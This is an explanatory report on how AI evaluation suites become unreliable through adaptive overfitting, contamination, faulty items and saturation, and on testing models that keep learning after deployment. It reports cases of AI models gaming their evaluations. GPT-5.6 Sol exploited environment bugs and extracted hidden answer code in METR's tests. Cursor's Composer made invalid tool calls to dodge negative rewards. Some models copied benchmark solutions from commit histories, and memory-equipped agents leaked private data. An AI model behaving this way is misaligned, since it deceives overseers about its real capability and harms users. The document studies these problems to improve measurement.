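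If the developer chose the old and new versions in the same way, the two biases roughly cancel, but not if one search was larger. When the baseline was the best of 5 candidates and the new version is the best of 100, selection inflates the new version's score by about 1.3 points more than the baseline's, which can hide a regression of that size. When the baseline came from the larger search, an equally good new version looks worse and the gate may block it.

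Choosing by score is still worthwhile when candidates differ in true quality. If true quality and score noise each have a standard deviation of one point, the top scorer among 20 candidates is on average about 2.6 points above the mean, and half of that lead comes from better quality.

### When one score shapes the next version

The table applies only if the developer made all the candidates before seeing any scores. Usually the scores from one round influence the next, and the bias can then grow much faster. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this with an attack on the public leaderboards of Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. On a test of 4,000 yes-or-no questions, it would work like this:

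1. Submit 1,000 lists of random answers.
2. Keep the 500 or so lists that score above 50%.
3. For each question, take the answer that most of these lists give, and submit the combined list.

The best single list would score about 52.6% and the combined list about 61%, but the combined list would still score 50% on any other questions. With k submissions and n questions, the bias from combining lists grows with √(k/n), while the bias from picking the best single list grows only with √(ln k / n).

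Developers such as OpenAI unintentionally do something similar when they test many small training changes separately and combine the ones that scored well. The effects of training changes don't add up as neatly as votes, so the bias is probably much smaller.

An ordinary-looking analysis can also make a test set misleading. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 random attributes unrelated to the labels a classifier had to predict. They kept attributes that seemed to correlate with the labels in both the training data and a *holdout*, a set of 10,000 examples reserved for testing. A classifier built from 500 of these attributes scored over 63% on the holdout, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

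### Algorithms that protect a test set

Dwork and colleagues propose putting a program called Thresholdout between the developer and the holdout. It compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the holdout. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score plus random noise and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops returning scores. In their experiment, this prevented the false 63% score.

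The *Ladder*, Blum and Hardt's algorithm for leaderboards, is simpler. The version that needs no tuning works as follows:

1. Score the new submission on the hidden questions.
2. Compare it item by item with the best submission so far.
3. If it is better by more than one standard error of the difference, publish its score and make it the new best.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder leaderboard gives no reward to a submission that is only slightly better by luck, so an attacker learns little. The worst-case error of an ordinary leaderboard grows tenfold when the number of submissions rises from 100 to 10,000, while the upper bound they prove for the Ladder's error grows by only about a quarter. When they replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the Ladder ranked them almost as Kaggle had.

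Neither algorithm suits a laboratory's regression tests well. The Ladder returns the same result for a candidate that matches the best version and for one that is five points worse, so it hides the regressions the test is meant to find. Thresholdout's guarantee requires a great deal of data. For 100 models, a budget of 10, an accuracy of two points and 95% reliability, the formula in the proof gives about 345 million items. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and they used looser ones in their experiment, but a developer who does the same gives up the guarantee. Both algorithms also do not show individual failures, which engineers need to read to fix them.

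A gate that returns only "pass" or "fail" is a more practical compromise. Dwork and colleagues show that a developer can account for this feedback by counting every sequence of answers the gate could give. With 32 versions, there are 2³² (about four billion) possible sequences. This is why ease.ml/ci needs so many more labelled examples when developers see the results.

### Why the damage in image tests was small

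In practice, researchers have overfitted much less than this theory allows. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues closely followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on ImageNet and by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Each point gained on the old test also corresponded to more than a point on the new one, whereas gains from overfitting should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new photographs were slightly harder.

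Competitions give similar results. Kaggle keeps part of each test for a private leaderboard, which it reveals only when the competition ends. A 2019 study of more than 100 Kaggle competitions by Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of severe overfitting, according to *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026). But people who deliberately exploit a leaderboard can overfit it. In a competition on detecting Higgs bosons in physics data, one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. It came first on the public leaderboard and eighth on the private one, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020).

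*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) offers an explanation. Image classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, so a lucky set of questions raises all their scores together, and choosing the highest scorer exaggerates its quality less. With 20 equally good versions and the report's 1,000-item suite, the highest score would be 2.4 points too high if the versions' errors were unrelated. It would be 1.3 points too high if any two versions differed on 10% of items.

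Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the bias that comes from choosing a model by its test score. They repeatedly trained 30 models with different settings and compared the one that scored best on the test set with the one that scored best on separate validation data. On the image task CIFAR-10, choosing by test score gained nothing in 48% of runs, almost always because both methods picked the same model. On a language task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, it gained nothing in only 13% of runs. The average bias was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs for 20 of 24 combinations of model design and task, and all four exceptions were on the language task. The ranking of the designs hardly changed.

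This is good evidence about picking the best of 30, but weaker evidence about years of development, because Fregonara and colleagues chose the settings at random, without using earlier scores.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The strongest evidence of this problem in language models comes from Chatbot Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million of the site's comparisons between models and found that it let some companies test many versions privately and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's leaderboard for images.

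To measure what a developer could gain by submitting several versions of a model and keeping the best score, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. The difference was within the margin of error, but four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. In a simulation, the best of 20 versions scored about 50 points higher than a single submission, though a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten versions. A 50-point lead means winning about 57% of votes. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise.

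In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, the site's operator, disputed the larger estimate that private testing could add 100 points or more. It also said that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases, according to a press report, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. But this doesn't remove the bias if the company chooses which model to release after seeing the scores.

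The site's operator, now called Arena, addressed the problem better in a later rule change. Under its policy, as updated on 30 April 2026, a score based on votes from before release stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes act as a fresh test, so a version chosen for its lucky early score should fall back to its real level. Companies must also confirm in writing that the model they tested is the one they will release, which was not the case for Meta's leading Llama 4 entry. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operator said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the entry to appeal to voters.

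### Why language models may overfit more

Image researchers mostly tried different designs and settings, whereas developers of language models also read the failures and write training data to correct them. This gives the model far more information about the suite than a score would. For example, a suite might contain 20 questions on tenancy law, of which the model fails 12, all about deposits. If the team writes 500 new training examples about deposits, the model may then answer 18 of the 20 correctly. The model has improved on deposits, but the 90% score overstates what it knows about tenancy law, because users who ask about evictions will notice no difference.

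Singh and colleagues measured how much training for one test can raise a model's score on it. They fine-tuned three copies of a model on data mixtures with 0%, 30% or 70% conversations from Chatbot Arena. On 500 difficult Arena prompts, a judge model preferred the copy fine-tuned on the 0% mixture to Llama 3.1 8B in 23.5% of comparisons, and the copy fine-tuned on the 70% mixture in 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. Some of the gain may come from contamination, because visitors to the site often repeat each other's prompts.

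Training on a reward signal can have a similar effect. If a developer trains a model to satisfy one judge model and then uses a similar judge in the regression suite, the model may score well because it has learned to produce what such judges rate highly. Thousands of training steps can exploit a judge's weakness more thoroughly than choosing among 20 finished candidates can. OpenAI's use of user ratings as a reward signal in the April 2025 GPT-4o update had the same weakness.

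Language models are also scored on many criteria. The Ladder works because a submission reveals information about the test set only when it sets a new record, and Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who react only to clear improvements protect a test in the same way. Allouah and Duchi show that this protection weakens when a version can set a record on coding, on safety or on any weighted average of the two. If the number of criteria is fixed, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions k, but if the number of criteria is proportional to that logarithm, the test set has to grow with √k.

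Allouah and Duchi tested this on four collections of language-model tests, using an attack like Blum and Hardt's. Each submission randomly assigned each question to one of two models. The attacker saw a submission's task scores only if no earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task. With this feedback, the attacker falsely reached first place in 95% of trials, meaning that it came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. When it saw only new records in the overall score, the rate was 49%. The attack used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than a release cycle normally involves, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem occurs in ordinary development.

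Careful development can still produce gains that largely carry over to new tests, as Olmo 3's maths gains over its predecessor did. The reassuring results from image tests therefore probably apply to choosing among finished candidates, but they are a poor guide to what happens when a team writes training data to target the weaknesses that a suite reveals.

### How to protect a suite

A *sealed test set* is a group of items that the developer uses only for a release decision. It works like the private leaderboard in a Kaggle competition. Developers can study the rest of the suite freely, then run the chosen candidate and the baseline once on the sealed items. *MLE-bench* (2024), a benchmark that gives AI agents old Kaggle competitions, uses the private leaderboards for scoring because some submissions had overfitted the public ones.

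A sealed test set has to be large enough to distinguish overfitting from noise. *MS MARCO* (2021), a benchmark for search engines, compared its leaderboard, which used 5,793 queries, with results on 45 private queries. There, the leading system ranked third or fourth on average, depending on the measure, but 45 queries are too few to show whether it had overfit.

A sealed test set works only if the developer accepts the result. After a failure, engineers will want to read the failed items, but once they do, those items belong in the development suite and the sealed set needs replacements. Testing new candidates on the same sealed set is also risky, because one may eventually pass by luck.

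Limits on queries reduce this risk. Kaggle restricts how often people can submit. It also rounds scores, but Blum and Hardt found that rounding to five decimal places gives no protection, because much larger differences still arise by chance. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena allow perhaps three private versions at a time and publish every score. Developers can similarly keep an internal record of each decision that relied on a suite, so reviewers know whether a candidate was the best of 3 or of 300. But limits do little if engineers can read the questions and write training data from them.

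*New items each cycle* give the best statistical protection because no earlier choice could have been based on results from them. However, they take a lot of work to write. A new set may also be harder or easier than the last, as happened with the new photographs, so the developer has to run the baseline on it too.

An outside holder can keep the test items and return only a verdict, which removes developers' temptation to look at them. This helps only if the holder counts attempts and refuses to let companies withdraw bad results. The holder must also protect the questions while running the model. When a company serves its model from its own computers, every test question passes through them, and Singh and colleagues note that companies can collect all the Chatbot Arena prompts sent to their models. The holder should therefore run the model on separate machines or have a contract that forbids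 the company from keeping the questions. It should also treat any items it has already sent as no longer secret.

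## How a fixed test suite goes out of date

A test suite goes out of date even if nobody uses it to choose between versions. Its items become too easy for newer models or end up in their training data, some items turn out to be faulty, and users start asking for other things.

### Saturation

A suite is *saturated* when models score so high on it that it no longer separates better models from worse ones. Successive versions all score near the top, and one or two items decide their order. To check for this, a developer can run the suite on two models that clearly differ on harder tasks. If they get the same score, the suite is saturated for models at that level.

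A saturated suite can still detect regressions. Suppose it has 500 items and the baseline passes 495 of them, or 99%. If a faulty update fails 20 of those and passes one that the baseline failed, the score falls to 95.2%. McNemar's statistic is (20 − 1)² / 21 = 17.2, far more than chance would be likely to produce.

A suite of 500 short exercises can't measure improvement once a model passes 495 of them, because a better version can gain only five. If it gains all five and loses none, the exact p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.06, so even a perfect score would not be a statistically significant improvement. The suite would also fail to detect a loss on harder work. A version that could no longer finish a three-day programming project might still pass 495 of the exercises.

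### The top of METR's suite

METR's best-known measurement has reached this ceiling. METR estimates how long each of its software tasks takes a skilled person, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's *50% time horizon*. This requires tasks the model fails as well as tasks it passes. METR's suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, the confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). In a February progress report, METR (2026) called the suite, which it had only just enlarged, "now nearly saturated". Since May, METR has warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

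Near the ceiling, the score depends heavily on the analysis. METR assumes that a model's chance of success on a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In March, METR (2026) recalculated the result for Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the imaginary model was strictly better than the real one. The real model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and there were no very long tasks to pull the far end down. A new version that merely stopped making careless mistakes could therefore look a quarter worse.

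METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task ruled out. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Sol's result depended on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
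|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that Sol was about level with Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the usual rule for scoring cheating. Under the most generous rule, it was far ahead of both. METR considered none of the figures robust, so it used the long-term trend and other scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. A developer comparing two versions should decide beforehand how to score cheating and track the cheating rate separately, since a candidate that cheats more than its baseline can look better or worse depending on the rule.

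METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models still have plenty of room to improve on such tasks, but people have to grade the results.

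### Contamination

One sign of contamination is that a model does better on a test's items than on fresh ones of the same kind. Another is that it solves items it shouldn't be able to solve. The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from public code that developers also use for training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems the company had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem statement did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the project had added this parameter around a later release.

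OpenAI then tested for contamination directly. For each problem, GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out details. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some items. Gemini did so when given only a problem's ID. Reproducing such text shows that a model has seen an item, but a model that doesn't reproduce any may still have benefited from seeing it. OpenAI didn't estimate how many points contamination had added to the models' scores.

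A developer can also check for contamination by comparing scores on public and private items, as METR did in March. About 15% of its tasks were public, and leaving them out usually changed a model's time horizon by 5 to 10% at most. For Opus 4.6, the horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a group of machine-learning tasks that mostly involve optimisation, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at, so it may reflect that strength rather than contamination. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no memorised answers. The public and private items need to be of the same kind, or a developer can mistake a model's strength at one kind of task for contamination.

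Contamination can look like progress if the newer version's training data contain more of the test. Removing test items from the training data can look like a regression, because the next version has to solve them without having seen them. A contaminated item will still reveal a serving fault, but it can hide the loss of a skill, because the model can recite a memorized answer.

### Faulty items

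Faulty items usually show up as problems that every version fails, so the best scores stall below 100%. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests were too strict, for example requiring a function name that the problem never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

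These flawed problems make up about 16% of the suite, or about 82 problems. If they were unsolvable, an uncontaminated model could score at most about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so a better model could gain little more without contamination. OpenAI stopped reporting the scores and recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, also moved its public dashboard to the new test, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains.

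OpenAI later audited the successor too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review led by AI agents judged 27.4% of the successor's 731 public tasks broken, and a group of engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. Some tests were too strict, and others were too lenient and passed incomplete work. A developer who inspects only failures will miss the lenient tests, so someone also needs to read a sample of the passes.

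The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task would score only 70%, so the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Those passes may come from lenient tests, lucky guesses or leaked answers, so a developer can't count them as evidence of better coding. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the test, and The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped it because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

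FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard unpublished mathematics problems, had similar trouble. Epoch AI had earlier checked a random sample and found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. In June, Epoch AI released a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that addressed errors in 42% of problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12, which left 338.

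Scores on the corrected version of FrontierMath rose across the board, but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The errors had therefore affected the scores more than the comparisons between models tested on the same version. But anyone who compared a new model's score on the corrected set with its predecessor's on the original would have mistaken some of the increase caused by the corrections for progress. Epoch AI avoided this by rescoring a selection of notable models, and it kept the original version available.

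### When users ask for different things

The items in a test suite can all be sound but no longer match how people use the model. Suppose a coding assistant's suite has 80% short functions and 20% changes across many files, which matched users' requests when the team wrote it, but users now mostly ask for the longer changes.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Short functions | 90% | 94% |
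| Changes across many files | 70% | 64% |
| Average with the suite's mix (80/20) | 86% | 88% |
| Average with today's mix (30/70) | 76% | 73% |

An outdated suite can show a 2-point gain for a new version when users get a 3-point loss. One warning sign is a suite score that rises while ratings or other measures of live use get worse. To check for this, a developer can regularly sort a sample of recent requests into the suite's categories and recalculate the average score, weighting each category by its share of the sample. The suite needs new items for requests that fit no category.

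Automatically graded tests may differ from real use from the start. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use models to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than forecasts based on METR's chart suggest. His comparison is about a gap between tests and work, not a change in the work, but it is a good reason to check a suite against real use before relying on it.

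### Replacing a suite without losing its history

Developers often replace a saturated test with a harder one whose scores aren't comparable, which breaks the long-term trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* criticized this in 2025. To preserve the history, a developer can give each edition of the suite a version number and record it with every score. For a few releases, it can run both editions on the baseline and each candidate, keeping the old suite as the release gate until it has measured the new suite's noise. It should also rerun as many old models as possible on the new suite.

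When an old model is no longer available, items that appear in both suites can link the two scales. For example, version A, now retired, might have been tested only on suite 1 and version B only on suite 2, with 200 items shared between the suites.

| | Suite 1 | Shared items | Suite 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 88% | 70% | Not run |
| Version B | Not run | 80% | 60% |

Comparing 88% with 60% would suggest a collapse, although B did better on the shared items. To estimate A's score on suite 2, the developer converts the scores to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretch the scale near 0% and 100%:

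1. On the shared items, A has 0.85 and B has 1.39, so B is 0.54 ahead.
2. On suite 2, B's 60% is 0.41.
3. If B's lead is the same there, A would have 0.41 − 0.54 = −0.13, which converts back to about 47%.

B's improvement on the new scale is therefore about 13 points. The link is rough, because with 200 items the 95% interval for A's score is about 36% to 58% if the developer treats the two shared scores as independent. The link also assumes that B leads A by the same amount on both kinds of items. Contamination of the shared items would distort the estimate. For example, if B had seen some of them in training and would otherwise have scored 75%, the estimate for A should have been 54%.

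### METR's revisions of January and March 2026

METR had to solve the same problem when it replaced the first edition of its suite. In January, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It reran 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available or needed a different harness. The table shows some of the 50% time horizons in minutes.

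| Model | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

The later GPT-4 looked clearly better than the earlier one on the first edition, but the two were almost equal on the second. Neither result is conclusive, because the uncertainty is large. Horizons fell for old models and rose for recent ones, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR attributes this to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks. It kept the first edition's estimates for the oldest models and combined them with the new estimates, and the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days.

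METR changed its harness at the same time, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both harnesses. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher with the old harness. On the new tasks, three models had almost the same time horizons with either harness, so most of the change in the estimates came from the tasks and from random variation.

The March revision changed only the calculation. METR had been using a penalty that made the fitted curves too shallow, and removing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A developer who compared an old version's February figure with a new version's March figure could have seen a regression even if the two versions were identical. METR could recalculate every model's horizon because it had kept the results of individual attempts. Its tracker still shows both editions of the suite and a dated list of changes.

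Even a carefully linked scale can mislead. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for the systems. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

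### Who should retire a test, and when

A developer whose models are scored on a test has the most data for judging that test, but also an interest in the outcome. OpenAI curated SWE-bench Verified, retired it, recommended its successor and then withdrew the recommendation. It published enough evidence for others to check its reasons, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company dropped a test because it was out of date or because rivals were scoring higher. Independent publishers are better placed to decide when to retire a public test, although they may also have ties to developers. For example, OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

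The maintainers of a private regression suite should decide whether to change it between releases, not while a candidate is failing one of its gates. They can stop using a saturated suite to measure progress once the baseline fails fewer than six items, but they should keep it for regression testing. For example, a refusal test that every version passes is still needed to catch the first version that fails it.

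The developer should remove or correct faulty items as soon as someone confirms the fault, then regrade the saved answers of both model versions. Contaminated items can stay as a check for serving faults but should no longer count towards a skill's score. If people now use the model differently, the developer can adjust the suite's weights, recalculate the baseline with them, and publish the result under a new suite version number.

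## Models that keep learning after deployment

The methods described so far rely on a version staying the same between its test and its replacement. If a developer keeps training a deployed model on its users' reactions, the test results soon describe a version that is no longer in use. With an update every five hours, the results of a test suite that takes three days describe a checkpoint that is 14 updates old, and the results of a safety evaluation that takes 20 business days describe one that is 134 updates old.

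Use can change a deployed model in three ways:

- **Shared weights.** The developer trains on many people's interactions and gives everyone the new weights. Only one version is current at a time, so the developer can test it before release.
- **Weights for one customer.** The developer trains separate weights, perhaps a small adapter, on one person's or organisation's interactions. The number of versions grows with the number of customers.
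- **Stored memory.** The weights stay fixed, but the software saves notes from past conversations and adds some of them to later prompts. The model's answers change although its version number does not, and every user's memory is different.

### Cursor's live training

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI models, has published two accounts of updating shared weights from live use. The first concerns Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and that Cursor trains it by reinforcement learning on whether people accept its suggestions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a probability p of acceptance, its expected reward is

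0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore favours a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%.

This kind of training needs reactions to the current weights, because reactions to an older version's suggestions don't show how people respond to the new one's. Cursor put each checkpoint into users' editors and collected their responses, which took 1.5 to 2 hours per step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Together, these changes mean people accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total, so the main benefit was fewer interruptions. Jain describes no test that a checkpoint had to pass before it reached users. Releasing a checkpoint without one may be reasonable for suggestions a programmer can ignore, but not for an agent that edits files and runs commands.

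Cursor does test its coding agent, Composer. In a post from March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current checkpoint.
2. It turns their reactions into reward signals and adjusts the weights.
3. It runs the new checkpoint on its test suites, including its own CursorBench, to check for significant regressions.
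4. If the results are good, it deploys the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and waiting times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't say how large the suites are or how big a drop counts as significant. They also don't say whether they compare a checkpoint with the previous one or an older one, although the choice of baseline matters a great deal.

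Cursor also reports two cases in which Composer learned to exploit its reward. In one, Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor solved this by counting those calls as failures. A fixed test suite could easily have missed the problem, because a model that makes invalid calls only on tasks it would have failed anyway gets almost the same score.

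The other case was more gradual. Part of the reward came from Composer's edits, so it was not penalised for code it did not write. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the share of responses with edits was falling, so it changed the reward to stabilise it.

Jackson and colleagues argue that models have a harder time getting away with cheating in live training, because real users complain when the work isn't done. They add that if a reward truly captures what users want, training a model to increase it must improve the model. In both cases, the reward failed to capture something that users plainly wanted, which shows how hard that condition is to meet.

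According to Jain, most other providers still trained on fixed data in 2025 and released a named model every few months. Cursor also releases named versions. Jackson and colleagues were exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations, which would give Cursor many versions to test at once.

### Agents that accumulate memory

Memory can make an agent less safe even when its weights don't change and nobody attacks it. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant at a medical practice that stores notes about a diabetic patient over several months. When another diabetic patient asks about medication, the assistant retrieves those notes and includes the first patient's details in its reply. A test suite that starts every test with an empty memory would miss this problem because it leaves out the accumulated notes.

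Counting an agent's failures over time doesn't show whether memory caused them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from an employee of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Violations accumulated whether or not the agent had memory, because the emails became more numerous and more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

The researchers therefore varied only the memory. They replayed the first 200 interactions, the first 400 and so on, and saved a copy of the memory each time. They then asked the agent the same 40 questions with each copy, without saving the answers. They also asked each question with no memory at all. They attributed a failure to the memory only if the answer without memory was safe and they could match the unsafe content to something the agent had retrieved.

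They tested eight memory designs this way. On two sets of synthetic office records, designs that search widely through old material reached violation rates of about 30% to 50%, while one that keeps only recent messages mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. Designs that summarise old material also tended to do worse, because a summary can merge facts about different people. Shuffling past interactions left most of the increase in place, so the amount of stored material mattered more than its order. These rates are not estimates for ordinary use, because they come from questions that had already caused a violation in a pilot run. Randomly chosen questions showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

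Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that run on a developer's own computer and keep their memory in text files. They filled the memory with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless notes, gave four models 20 routine programming jobs, and checked whether the agents exposed planted passwords. The exposure rate rose with the length of the memory in all seven combinations of model and platform tested. GPT-5.4 reached 10% on one platform and 30% on the other, a difference of only four jobs. No agent pointed out that its actions were unsafe.

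Memory can also distort an agent's decisions without leaking anything. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied how stored preferences affect the settings an agent chooses for its tools. For example, a note that someone likes to save money might lead an agent to buy too little backup storage for a hospital. Across 105 scenarios and eight models, such notes degraded the settings in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral notes. The researchers repeatedly refined the scenarios to provoke the failure, so these are also stress-test figures. Prompt instructions and relevance filters did not fully solve the problem. *MemEvoBench* (2026), which exposes agents to misleading memories, noisy tool results and biased feedback over several rounds, also found that fixed instructions were not enough.

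Developers can turn this method into a regression test by saving a few realistic memories of different lengths and running the safety items with each one and with none. They need to repeat the test whenever they change the weights, because users keep their old memories and a new model may respond to them differently.

### What happens when each update counts as a release

The most direct way to test a model that keeps changing is to require every update to pass the usual regression tests. If the developer runs the 1,000-item suite on each update and 10% of the items change result, the smallest drop the developer can reliably detect is about 2.8 percentage points.

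If each update lowers the true score by 0.2 points, the gate will rarely block one. A one-sided 5% test against the previous version blocks an update when the measured score drops by more than about 1.6 points. That happens to 5% of updates that leave the true score unchanged and 7.4% of those that lower it by 0.2 points, so about 93% of the harmful updates pass. After 50 of them, which takes about ten days at one every five hours, the model has lost 10 points.

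Developers can detect the small losses once they add up by comparing each update with a fixed earlier version, called an *anchor version*. The table shows the chance that each comparison raises an alarm.

| Updates since the anchor | Time | Total loss | Alarm, against previous version | Alarm, against anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 hours | 0.2 points | 7% | 7% |
| 5 | 1 day | 1 point | 7% | 26% |
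| 10 | 2 days | 2 points | 7% | 64% |
| 14 | 3 days | 2.8 points | 7% | 88% |
| 25 | 5 days | 5 points | 7% | over 99% |

The suite can reliably detect the loss after about 14 updates. Detection may take longer in practice, because a model that has drifted further from the anchor will usually change more of its answers. If 20% of the items change, the smallest reliably detectable drop is 4 points, which takes 20 updates to accumulate.

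The developer can store the anchor's answers and rerun the anchor only occasionally, so the comparison takes little compute. But an old anchor becomes too easy to beat. If the model gains 5 points in its first month and then loses 5, it scores the same as the anchor, although users have lost a month's improvement. A developer can avoid this by keeping the original anchor and adding a new one whenever a version passes a full round of tests.

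The gate will also block some good updates. A one-sided 5% test rejects one sound update in 20, or about one every four days if updates come every five hours. Each false alarm does little harm, because the developer loses only five hours of training and can try again with the next batch. False alarms become harmful if engineers get used to them and start dismissing alarms. Over 14 updates, the gate has a 51% chance of blocking at least one if all are sound and a 66% chance if each loses 0.2 points, so an occasional blocked update is almost no evidence of drift.

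### Whether a fixed suite can still validate the model

One reason not to rely on release tests is the number of versions. If a million people each have a model with its own weights or memory, and a short suite costs $100 per version, one round of tests would cost $100 million, and every further conversation would change the versions again. Al-Tawaha and colleagues therefore argue that the safety of models with memory has to be measured over time, because a single snapshot can't capture it.

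Adaptive overfitting is another risk, because one update every five hours makes about 1,750 a year that must all pass the same tests. Cursor's method is partly protected because its reward comes from users' reactions, not the test questions.

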